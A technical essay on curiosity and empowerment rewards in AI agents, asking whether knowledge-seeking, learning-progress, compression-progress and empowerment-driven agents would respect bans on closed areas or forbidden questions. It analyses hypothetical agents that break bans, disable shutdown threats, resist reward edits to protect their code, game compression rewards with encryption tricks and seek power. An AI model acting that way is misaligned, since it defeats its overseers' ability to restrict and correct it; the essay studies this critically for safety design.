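Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed this defect by replacing entropy with information gain. They proved three things about the new agent, which they call KL-KSA (for Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent):

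- It does not treat noise as information.
- It learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.
- It avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

The idea of maximising information gain was older than the 2013 agent. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a 2018 paper, cites both the agent and 1995 work by Storck and colleagues. The 2013 work was new in applying the idea to every computable environment, including those that involve chance. At a seminar that summer, Orseau explained that AIXI doesn't explore its whole environment, and that he and his colleagues wanted an ideal agent that does (summarised in Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013, *Reinforcement Learning*).

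Nobody can build this agent exactly. Leike and Hutter show that a program could get as close as you like to the agent's best policy by running for long enough, but nobody would know when it had run long enough. Aslanides and colleagues present agents of this family as models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. The theorems therefore describe what information gain favours with unlimited computing power, and a real agent with the same reward might fall well short of that.

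### Why the agent learns about actions it does not take

The second of these results matters most for a closed area. A Bayesian agent that seeks reward learns to predict what follows from its own actions but, as Leike and Hutter point out, generally doesn't learn what would have followed from the others. AIXI could flip A for a lifetime and remain ignorant of F. KL-KSA could not, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

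1. If the agent's remaining hypotheses disagree about the outcome of some action, trying the action has a positive expected information gain.
2. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected gain, so it either tries the action or does something that will teach it more.
3. There is a limit to how much it can learn. If its prior has an entropy of 5 nats, its expected gains can't add up to more than 5 nats over its whole life, so the more instructive alternatives run out.
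4. In the end, no action within reach has much expected gain left. The remaining hypotheses must then agree about every such action, including the ones the agent never took.

(This sketch assumes that the prior has finite entropy and that the agent can come back later to an action it has put off.)

An action with an uncertain outcome is therefore always worth trying, and the agent skips only actions whose outcomes it already knows. A ban on a closed area can hold only until the agent has nothing better to learn elsewhere. With four independent coins, the agent would break the ban immediately, because F is already the best option.

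Because the agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, it could work out what is inside the containment room without entering, but only if the evidence it is allowed to see were sufficient. Even then, it would break any ban on finding out what is inside.

Giving the agent a task does not remove the problem if its designers also want a guarantee that it will eventually do the task well. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a design by Tor Lattimore that combines AIXI with KL-KSA. The agent works for reward unless the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, in which case it explores for a whole planning period. The guarantee requires the threshold to shrink towards zero. Similarly, any agent that explores enough to be sure of the best policy must eventually try everything.

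Suppose that BayesExp looks only one flip ahead and the threshold starts at 0.3 nats. The agent works on its task until the threshold drops below 0.193, then stops to explore by flipping F, the only coin worth flipping at that point. The permitted coins wouldn't justify an interruption until the threshold fell below 0.005.

### The maze experiments

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter report toy experiments in which their agent behaved as the theory predicts. Aslanides and colleagues later tested approximate versions of several idealised agents in small mazes, usually ten tiles by ten. The agents could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile dispensed 100 points with a probability of 0.75. An agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for each collision with a wall. The agents planned six steps ahead, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 runs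 for each agent.

The results depended heavily on which hypotheses the agents started with. In one version, the agents knew the maze's layout and only had to find the dispenser. Once the entropy seekers found it, they stayed there, because its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn after finding the dispenser, so it wandered at random.

In the other version, the agent was uncertain about every tile. KL-KSA explored much more of the maze than the entropy seekers did. In one run shown in the paper, it found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept going. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still learning a little from tiles it had already visited, just as the coin-flipping agent still learns a little from A.

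None of the tiles was off limits, so the experiments don't test a ban directly. But the agent ignores a dispenser that gives 75 points a visit on average, because points are not part of its reward. If designers announced a 1,000-point penalty for one tile, the agent would likewise have no reason to avoid that tile, and might have something new to learn. To deter it, they would have to subtract the penalty from the information gain itself.

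Information gain makes it easier to set the size of such a penalty. Aslanides and colleagues note that surprisal has no upper limit, while the information gain from one observation can't exceed the entropy of a uniform prior over a finite list of hypotheses. With 100 possible places for the dispenser, the limit is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

The experiments also show that an area is attractive only if the agent's hypotheses leave something about it uncertain. If the designers fixed the contents of one tile in the agent's model, the agent would expect to learn nothing there. A related idea is to reward the agent only for information about chosen questions.

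### Traps and bans

The result about traps looks more promising, since it describes a place that a knowledge seeker stays out of. A trap here is a situation that the agent can never leave and in which it observes the same things whatever it does. It has no value for an agent that seeks information, because the agent gains nothing from a future it can already predict. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau explains that one might expect the agent to jump in because everything in a trap is predictable, which would be ideal if the agent's goal were to predict the future perfectly.

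A knowledge-seeking agent avoids an area only if entering would end its learning, which is not true of most closed areas. The agent can leave a containment room, for example, and would learn a lot inside. It has no reason to avoid an area that is dangerous only to other people.

Designers could try to turn a ban into a trap by threatening to shut the agent down for good if it enters. Say that the threat works with probability $q$. The agent could still learn $K$ nats on permitted ground and another 1.9 nats from F. If the shutdown comes before it learns anything from F, entering is worth $(1-q)(1.9+K)$ and staying out is worth $K$. The agent enters when

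$$K < \frac{1.9\,(1-q)}{q}$$

If the threat works nine times in ten, the agent stays out as long as it expects to learn more than about 0.21 nats from A, B and C together. Suppose it has time for 100 more flips of each coin. If it has already flipped A, B and C 100 times each, it expects to learn about 1 more nat from them, so it stays out. After 1,000 flips each, it expects to learn only about 0.14 nats more, so it goes in.

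The threat of shutdown deters the agent less as it learns, because it has less left to learn and so less to lose. If the shutdown were certain to work, the threat would still deter the agent, but the agent would then gain by finding a way to disable the shutdown. A temporary shutdown would have little effect at any stage, since the agent could learn the same things afterward.

### The delusion box

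The case for knowledge seekers as safe agents began with a different problem, that of agents that cheat by controlling their own inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. They ask what four kinds of ideal agent would do with one:

- A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward for ever. Suppose it would otherwise average half the maximum. By their argument, it will use the box at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box works.
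- A goal seeker, which needs to see certain observations to count its goal as achieved, programs the box to show them as soon as that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- A prediction seeker earns its reward for correct forecasts, so it has the box show something perfectly predictable and ignores the rest of the world.
- A knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the program, so it knows what the box will show, and the only way to learn more is to look at the real world.

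Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's own code. The reinforcement learner acts almost purely to survive, since it can get maximum reward just by staying intact and keeping its delusion box running. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it gets no reward for survival alone. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence.

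They call their results "statements" with "arguments" because most lack a formal proof, and the statement about the knowledge seeker is about an ideal version that already knows its environment. Their knowledge seeker is also the entropy-seeking kind, which is designed for deterministic environments. It can't fool itself with the box, but it could still spend its life watching random noise, which Orseau said in the interview could well be called self-delusion. KL-KSA neither fools itself with the box nor gets stuck watching noise.

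This good behaviour is a disadvantage, however, when designers want to keep the agent out of an area. An agent that can fake its reward has little interest in the containment room, except perhaps as a threat to its own survival. Of the four agents, only the knowledge seeker always needs more information from the real world. Because it guards its code, it may also resist designers who later try to close an area by editing its reward. If the edit removed all its interest in F, the agent would lose the 1.9 nats it had expected to learn there, so its current reward gives it a reason to prevent the edit.

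### "Knowledge cannot be faked"

Orseau told Muehlhauser that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent can't put new knowledge into the world for itself to find, because it already knows what it put there. He wasn't entirely sure, but thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

The argument is sound for an agent that remembers everything it has learned, as an ideal Bayesian agent does. However, a neural network often forgets old material while it trains on new material, so a bonus like VIME's could reward it for learning the same thing twice.

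The argument also covers only faking by the agent itself. Information gain measures how far beliefs move, and beliefs can move towards something false. If the designers secretly replaced F with another coin, the agent would still earn 0.193 nats for the first flip but would learn nothing about the real F. Designers could use such a decoy to protect a forbidden question. But a capable agent would allow for a swap, so the real F would still be unknown to it and worth looking for.

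Even if the claim were fully true, it would concern only whether the agent's knowledge is real. It places no limit on what the knowledge is about or how the agent obtains it. It also rules out a harmless substitute, because an agent that could satisfy its curiosity about the containment room with an invented answer would have no reason to go in.

### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI built to be maximally curious and to try to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming the AI with a morality, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

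The theory of knowledge seekers gives this argument some support. An agent that plans far ahead avoids traps because they would end its learning. For a similar but weaker reason, it would avoid destroying anything it could still learn a lot from. Humans are complicated and keep doing new things, so wiping them out would usually waste information.

But the agent would protect people only while it learned more from them than it could by using the same land, energy and computers in other ways. Musk compared a world with people to an empty one, and an advanced AI would have many other options. It might learn more by replacing most cities with telescopes and keeping a few thousand people for study. The value of people would also fall as the agent came to understand them, just as the value of A fell after 100 flips. How quickly it would fall is an open question, and the argument depends on the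 answer, because people would keep their value for as long as they surprised the agent for reasons other than chance.

Being interesting to a knowledge-seeking agent is also poor protection against its experiments. Nineteenth-century naturalists were fascinated by rare birds and shot them to study them. A knowledge seeker learns most from situations whose outcomes it can't predict, and it can usually predict people's behavior better on an ordinary day than in a famine or an epidemic. Information gain has no term for harm, so harm counts against an experiment only if it reduces what the agent can learn later.

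None of this gives the agent a reason to respect a ban, even if Musk is right that such an agent would keep humanity alive. An agent that finds people interesting has an extra reason to want the answer to the virology laboratory's forbidden question about bird-virus mutations, because the answer bears on what could happen to them. Knowing the answer does not kill anyone, so a concern for preserving humanity wouldn't stop the agent from working it out. The risk that somebody misuses the answer reduces the agent's reward only if the misuse would leave the agent with less to learn.

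## Learning progress and compression progress

An information-gain reward requires an agent to keep probabilities for a list of hypotheses, which few working programs can do. A learning-progress reward is easier to compute. The agent earns it whenever its predictions improve, whatever kind of predictor it uses. Compression progress is a variant that counts the bits the agent saves in describing its past experience.

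Unlike the earlier rewards, these rewards in their simplest form are zero for a forbidden area the agent has never entered, because the agent needs some experience of an area before its predictions there can improve. The agent is therefore indifferent to the area, but only until its first contact with it.

### Rewarding the fall in error

The first curious program earned its reward from wrong predictions. As Schmidhuber points out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), this optimistically assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The assumption fails for noise, and also for regular patterns that are too hard for that particular predictor to learn. His 1991 program rewarded improvement instead, using a second module that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise pushed the predictor back and forth but hardly changed it in the long run,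 so the second module learned to forecast little change from noise.

Suppose a robot can look at television static, where its prediction error is always 0.9, a blank wall, where the error is 0.02, or a squeaky toy, where the error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. If the robot is rewarded for error, it will watch the static, but if it is rewarded for progress in reducing error, it will look at the toy. A robot that only minimised its error would stare at the wall, so minimising prediction error is different from maximising prediction progress, although *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* equates the two.

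Progress is harder to measure than error. If the robot simply compared its latest error with the one before, it could earn a reward by turning from the television to the wall, because its error would drop from 0.9 to 0.02 without its learning anything. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, solved this by comparing errors only within groups of similar situations. The method, which they published with Verena Hafner in 2007, works roughly like this:

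1. The robot records each experience: the situation, the action it took and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on the experiences in that region.
4. For each region $R$, the program subtracts the average recent error from the average error $\tau$ steps earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress:

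$$LP_R(t) = \bar e_R(t-\tau) - \bar e_R(t)$$

5. The robot works out which region each possible action would fall into and chooses the action whose region has the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

Researchers tested a reward for learning progress on a robot dog. They placed it on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could swat and a second robot that responded to its sounds. The dog started with disorganised movements and moved on to harder activities as it stopped making progress on easier ones.

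A robot's incentive to enter a closed area depends a lot on how the program divides situations into regions. The regions cover every possible situation, including those the robot has never been in. If the containment room has its own region, that region's learning progress is zero. If the program groups the room with the corridor outside, where the robot is learning quickly, the robot has as much reason to enter the room as to stay in the corridor.

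### Counting the bits saved

A good predictor can also compress data, because an observation it expects takes only a few bits to record. Schmidhuber uses this to measure progress across everything the agent has ever observed:

$$r^{i}_{t+1} = C(p_t,\, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the agent's whole history, $p_t$ is its old model and $p_{t+1}$ is its new one. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits needed to describe history $h$ with model $p$, including the bits for the model itself. Both models must describe the same history, or the reward would partly reflect the history getting longer.

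Suppose the agent has seen 64 binary digits that consist of 0110 repeated 16 times. Its old model treats each digit as a fair coin flip, so the history takes 64 bits. Once the agent notices the repetition, it needs, say, 10 bits for the instruction to repeat a block of four digits, 4 bits for the block and 6 bits for the number of repetitions. The new description takes 20 bits instead of 64, so the reward is 44. If the next 64 digits continue the pattern, the models from before and after those digits both describe all 128 digits in 20 bits, so the reward is zero and the agent is bored with the string even though it can predict it perfectly.

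If an agent starts with no history, its total reward over any period is the number of bits needed to encode its observations as they arrived minus the number needed to encode the whole history at the end. In the example, this is 64 − 20 = 44. An agent that noticed the pattern only after 128 digits would receive 108, so slow learning can bring more reward than fast learning. The total is greatest when observations are hard to compress at first and easy to compress later.

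Schmidhuber's examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen of white noise. Whether something is boring also depends on the learner. The decimal digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often digits occur, but a short program can generate all of them. An agent able to find that program would earn a large reward from digits that would always bore a simpler agent.

People seem to have a similar preference for things they can partly predict. Nagel's lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023) describes an experiment in which most people were more curious about trivia questions when they were moderately confident of the answer than when they were sure or had no idea.

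Rewarding learning progress could make a closed field unattractive even to an agent that has had some contact with it. A robot that knows no biology would learn little from a day in the containment room because it could not interpret anything it saw. But this protection weakens as the robot learns permitted biology. The better it understands ordinary flu viruses, the faster it could learn about the forbidden ones, and the more reward it would earn from studying them.

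### The coins before and after the first flip

Under Schmidhuber's formula, the next flip of the permitted coin A has an expected reward of about 0.005 nats, ignoring the small amount of storage the estimates need, because 100 earlier flips have left little to learn. The forbidden coin F has no history to compress, so it scores zero if the agent ranks topics by past progress.

An obedient agent's reward for F stays at zero while its rewards for the permitted coins fall towards zero, so it ends up with almost no preference among the four. Under the count bonus, by contrast, 10,000 flips each of A, B and C made F a hundred times as attractive as any of them.

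One flip of F changes this. The agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the flip and 2/3 after seeing heads, which shortens its description of that flip by $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29 nats. The reward is the same for tails. The expected reward is about 0.20 for the second flip and 0.15 for the third. F therefore gives the most reward on the first flip, and the expected reward for its second flip is still about 40 times that for another flip of A.

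*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of learning progress that measures only how much better the model predicts the newest observation after learning from it. The paper proves that, for independent trials such as coin flips, this reward is on average at least as large as the information gain. In the example, the reward is 0.009 nats for A and 0.29 for F's first flip, while the information gains are 0.005 and 0.19. Once the agent has touched F, learning progress attracts it to F for much the same reason as information gain does.

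### How the indifference ends

An agent rewarded only for past progress has no reason at the start to try one thing over another, because it has not yet made progress anywhere. Designers have to get it exploring some other way, and the usual methods also lead it to F.

The simplest method is to give every untried option a high starting value, so that the agent tries everything at least once. If each coin starts at 0.5 nats, coin F has a higher estimated value than any coin the agent has already tested, so the agent flips it next.

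Random trials take longer. Nagel describes a common rule in which an agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally picks one at random, so that it doesn't miss something better. If it picks at random 5% of the time and F is one of four options, it has a 1.25% chance of flipping F on each flip and a 72% chance of flipping F at least once in 100 flips. A single accidental flip is enough to make F the most rewarding topic.

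The third way is for the agent to forecast its future progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a self-improving system needs such a forecast because it must decide where to spend effort before it knows what the effort will yield. In Schmidhuber's 2008 theory, the ideal agent also maximises expected future progress. With a forecast, not knowing about F is again a reason to explore it. An agent that expects F to behave like a typical coin expects 0.29 nats of progress from the first flip.

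Simulations show how an agent can forecast the intrinsic reward of going somewhere it has never been. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave agents a prior under which an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state. The agents used this prior to estimate the intrinsic reward that each action would eventually bring. The researchers did not test learning progress, but the same planning method would work with it. Agents that sought information gain were, with few exceptions, the best at discovering every state, which gives designers a reason to prefer agents that look ahead.

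Elmoznino and colleagues build the forecast into their policies by training them on many environments from the same family before they explore a new one. In one test, the policy chose where to sample an unknown function on a checkerboard where some tiles gave noisy readings. A policy trained for surprise did worse than random choice, while policies trained for progress matched one trained directly on the test score. The noisy tiles were always in the same places, so a good policy could learn in advance which to avoid. Similarly, an agent trained in a thousand simulated laboratories could learn that unopened rooms tend to be rewarding, and enter the real one already disposed to open them.

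Forecasting progress is difficult, though. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that something interesting becomes boring as the learner improves, that measuring real progress can take a full training run, and that it is hard to tell which data caused an improvement. They therefore look for a simple signal in past progress. They prove that, in an abstract model of compressing strings, expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and they find the same trend in experiments with three simple computing systems.

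If this carries over to research topics, which they did not test, the timing of a ban matters. A field that designers close after years of stagnation would look unpromising to a curious AI, but one closed just after a breakthrough would look like the best place to work. Bans often come soon after breakthroughs. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, soon after two laboratories had made it spread between ferrets.

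### Puzzles made to be solved

In October 2009, Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported his claim that what matters is the change in the number of bits an agent needs as it learns. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was in the audience, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art.

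Yudkowsky objected during the questions that the AI could do much better by building a machine that generates a random secret key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the stream is a million zeros. Without the key, the encrypted stream looks like noise, so recording it takes a million bits. Once the machine reveals the key, the AI can replace the whole recording with the key and a short instruction, which earns it a reward of more than 999,000 bits. The machine can then pick a new key and repeat the process. The AI won't get bored, because knowing that every stream will turn out to be zeros doesn't help it predict the encrypted digits.

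One reply is that an agent earns nothing from a puzzle if it already has the solution. If the agent encrypts the zeros with a key that its model knows, the model can predict the stream from the start and there are no bits to save. This rules out the simplest version of the trick, but Yudkowsky's machine generates the key outside the agent and hides it until the end. A key could also be hidden within the agent. In Schmidhuber's design, one program chooses the actions and another compresses the history, so the first could learn to keep a key from the second.

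Another reply is that the trick depends on limited computing power. A compressor with unlimited time could try every key and find the pattern soon after the stream became longer than the key. It would need about 256 bits to encode the stream on arrival and about the same to store it afterwards, so the reward would be close to zero. This is correct, but Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power. He also offers a measure that counts running time, adding one bit each time it doubles. A decryption taking a billion steps would add only about 30 bits, so this measure would barely affect the machine.

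A more practical answer is that curiosity need not be the agent's only goal. If the designers add a capped curiosity bonus to a task reward, saving a million bits might earn the agent no more than an ordinary discovery. The agent could still run the machine repeatedly, so the cap works only if the task gives more reward than a steady supply of capped bonuses.

The objection is a thought experiment, but it identifies a real weakness in the formula, which rewards bits saved whether or not they concern anything important. The knowledge seeker in Ring and Orseau's argument had no lasting use for a delusion box because it had written the box's program, but an agent rewarded for compression progress does have a lasting use for a box whose program is hidden from it.

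Such an agent might stay out of the containment room, since the machine gives it far more reward than viruses would. But it would stop doing research, and it would still have a reason to enter any closed area with resources for running more machines, such as a restricted computing cluster.

### Curiosity about one question

All the rewards so far go to the agent for being in a situation where it learns, and so encourage it to find more situations like that one. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, argue that human curiosity often works differently. Someone who sees part of a sentence on a mug doesn't keep staring at the same side. They turn the mug round, read the rest and lose interest. This is specific curiosity, and the prototype has three of its properties:

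- Directedness: the agent heads straight for the place where it expects to find the answer.
- Cessation when satisfied: once it has the answer, it has no reason to go back there.
- Voluntary exposure: it learns to return to places that raise questions.

Ady and colleagues built an agent for a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Visiting the centre square triggered its curiosity, and the program picked one of several squares near the top as the place where the answer was. The agent had two sets of values. A temporary set, zero at the target and negative elsewhere, led it to the answer and disappeared when it arrived. A persistent set held its long-term preferences, and the agent updated it with this error signal:

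$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \big[V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)\big]$$

$V$ is the persistent value, $V_{\text{curious}}$ is the temporary value, and the agent moves from square $x$ to square $x'$. The reward $R$ is always zero. If the temporary value at the centre is −4 and all persistent values are zero, $\delta$ is +4 and the centre becomes more valuable. At the target the temporary value is zero, so nothing is added. After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the centre had the highest persistent value and the answer squares had little persistent value.

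Curiosity about a specific question is easier to keep out of a closed area when the agent can get the answer by permitted means. An agent that wants to know whether coin A favours heads has its answer after 100 flips and has no interest in coin F. If its question is about the containment room, it could get the answer from a colleague or a published paper and would then have no reason to enter. A novelty bonus would still reward it for going in.

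However, if the only answer lies inside the closed area, directedness makes the problem worse, because the agent plans a route to the answer instead of drifting there by chance. In the prototype, the temporary values disappear only when the agent reaches the target, so an agent that could never reach it would stay curious indefinitely. Ady and colleagues also list transience as a property of specific curiosity, meaning that it can lapse when something else takes the learner's attention, but the prototype doesn't include transience.

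Voluntary exposure causes a subtler problem. The agent's lasting preference is for the place that raises the question, and the agent may be allowed to go there. If a locked door makes the agent wonder what is behind it, the agent may learn to keep returning to the door. This would break no rule, but the agent would often be in a position to get in if somebody left the door open.

Designers also have to control which questions the agent asks. The prototype's designers hard-coded both the square that triggered curiosity and the possible answers, and left open how an agent might notice gaps in its knowledge. Ady and colleagues explain that a learner can be curious about something once it can describe what it doesn't know in terms of what it does know. A ban can supply that description. An agent that has never thought about bird flu might start to wonder which mutations let the virus spread between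 mammals if its instructions forbid it to find out.

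## Empowerment as a reward for new capabilities

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do, whereas novelty, information gain and learning progress reward it for what it encounters or learns. It measures, in bits, how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, so an agent with this reward prefers situations that leave it more options. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open.

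This reward gives an agent no incentive to learn a forbidden fact that provides no control over anything, but a strong and lasting incentive to acquire a forbidden capability.

### The channel from actions to observations

Engineers rate a telegraph line by its channel capacity, the most information it can carry each time someone uses it. If an operator can send eight signals and the clerk at the other end never confuses them, the capacity is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one signal among eight. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a line of this kind, which runs from the agent's actions to its own later observations. Its empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of that line:

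$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of one or more actions, $S'$ is what the agent observes after the last of them, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the later observation. $H$ is entropy. The first entropy is large when the agent can reach many different observations. The second is the uncertainty about the observation that remains after the agent has chosen its actions. Television static gives no empowerment, because nothing the agent does affects it.

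Suppose a robot chemist can reliably make eight distinguishable compounds. Its empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A forbidden technique would let it make eight more, raising its empowerment to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If the technique instead produced one of the eight new compounds at random, the robot would gain only one more option, and its empowerment would rise to $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. A novelty bonus would still reward it for each new compound.

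The formula takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment a measure of possibility. The robot would earn the fourth bit for having the technique even if it never made the new compounds. Banning use of the technique therefore does not change the reward for acquiring it, unless the designers also exclude the banned actions from the calculation.

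### How to estimate it

When every action has one certain result, a program only has to count the distinguishable results, as in the example. When chance plays a part, the standard method for small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every possible sequence of actions the same probability.
2. For each sequence, measure how much its likely observations differ from the average over all sequences.
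3. Make the distinctive sequences more probable and the others less probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate of the capacity stops changing.

The number of action sequences grows quickly with their length. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute", so researchers usually approximate it.

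One approximation assumes that actions have a simple, proportional effect on the state, plus bell-shaped noise. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, made this work for agents that see only images. They trained neural networks to translate images and action sequences into short lists of numbers for which the assumption roughly holds. The capacity is then

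$$C = \max_{p_i} \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \log(1 + \sigma_i\, p_i), \qquad \sum_i p_i = P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the agent can push the state in direction $i$, $p_i$ is the effort it puts into that direction, and $P$ is its total effort. A fast procedure called water-filling finds the best split, which puts the most effort where actions have the most effect.

### Forbidden facts and forbidden capabilities

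Empowerment gives the agent zero reward for learning the bias of the forbidden coin F. The agent can flip F just as well before it knows the bias as afterwards, and it can't control how the coin lands, so learning the bias gives it no new options.

Some facts do give control, however. Suppose an agent has to press one of two switches and knows that one turns on a lamp and the other a heater, but not which is which. As far as it can tell, each switch is equally likely to turn on either device, so it can't choose the outcome and its estimated empowerment is zero. Once it learns which switch is which, its estimate rises to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues note more generally that an agent's estimate of its own empowerment depends on the quality of its world model.

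| What the agent acquires | Information gain (once) | Increase in empowerment (as long as it lasts) |
|---|---|---|
| The result of F's first flip | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Which of the two switches is which | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The forbidden technique, if it already knows how the technique works | 0 | 1 bit |

The virology laboratory's forbidden question about bird-virus mutations could belong in either of the first two rows. The answer is like the bias of F if the agent has no way to act on it, but it is a recipe if the agent can order synthetic DNA. Giving the agent a new tool can therefore make the same fact attractive to it, even if the designers don't change its reward or the ban.

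Control also adds to empowerment only if the agent can observe its effects. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, it had more empowerment near the box. When it could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was the same on every square. Designers could use this to make a forbidden capability less attractive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control, and a designer could exclude the virus samples from that selection. The agent would then gain nothing from controlling the samples themselves, but it would still gain from controlling anything in the containment room that affected the parts it does sense.

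An agent driven only by empowerment also explores poorly. Salge and colleagues note that it has no incentive to leave a place it knows little about if it has plenty of control there. Designers may therefore add a curiosity reward. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) pairs empowerment with information gain, because an agent needs a good model of its environment to compute its empowerment. An agent with both rewards would again have an incentive to enter F.

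### A reward that does not wear off

A novelty bonus runs out as an agent collects it, but empowerment lasts as long as the capability does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not on how often the agent has been in the state.

If the robot chemist earns its empowerment as a reward at every step, the forbidden technique adds 1 bit to the reward at each step for as long as the robot has it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent extra bit per step adds up to 100 bits. By comparison, the first 100 flips of F would earn about 2.7 bits of information gain in total. A one-off penalty for acquiring the technique would have to outweigh all the extra rewards that follow.

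An empowerment reward can also make a forbidden area less attractive over time, whereas a novelty bonus makes it more attractive. A fixed set of forbidden outcomes adds less to the reward as the agent's permitted options increase. Eight extra compounds are worth 1 bit to a robot that can already make eight, but only about 0.01 bits to one that can already make a thousand.

This protection fails if the forbidden capability combines with everything else the agent can do. An independent on/off choice, for example, doubles the number of possible outcomes, so it adds 1 bit of empowerment no matter how many outcomes there were before. Administrator access and extra computing power probably combine in this way.

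The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm an outcome does. A ninth compound adds 0.17 bits whether it is a dye or a nerve agent. Releasing the nerve agent might reduce the robot's later options, but keeping the ability to make it does not.

### Staying out of dead ends

Rewarding empowerment can make an agent more cautious. An agent with zero empowerment can't affect anything it observes, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids being destroyed or trapped. In a ten-by-ten maze, with the agent looking five moves ahead, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. The most confined positions had the lowest values.

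Zhao and colleagues tested adding empowerment to the reward as a safety measure. Their agent, a ball in a square box, had to get past a thick wall to a goal. It could take a shorter route through a narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wider one. Empowerment was lower in the narrow tunnel because the ball often bumped into the sides and could reach fewer places within five steps. Combining empowerment with the reward for reaching the goal could make the agent prefer the longer, safer path.

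The experiment supports only a narrow claim, because the tunnel was dangerous only in that it restricted the ball's movement, and hitting a wall just pushed the ball back. An agent with this reward would avoid a containment room where it might get locked in, but it would be attracted to a control room with an open door and a hundred working instruments. Danger to anyone else would not affect either choice.

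### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Empowerment-driven agents seek power by design, but agents with quite different goals may also do so. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do there on average across many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \big]$$

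$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward, discounted by $\gamma$, that the agent could collect from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the distant future.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent's power is 1/2. If it can choose one of $k$ states and stay there, its power is the expected value of the highest of $k$ random numbers, $k/(k+1)$. If we treat each compound as such a state, the robot chemist's power is 0.89 without the forbidden technique and 0.94 with it. Each of the 16 compounds is equally likely to be the best, so the robot does better with the technique for half of all goals and no worse for the other half.

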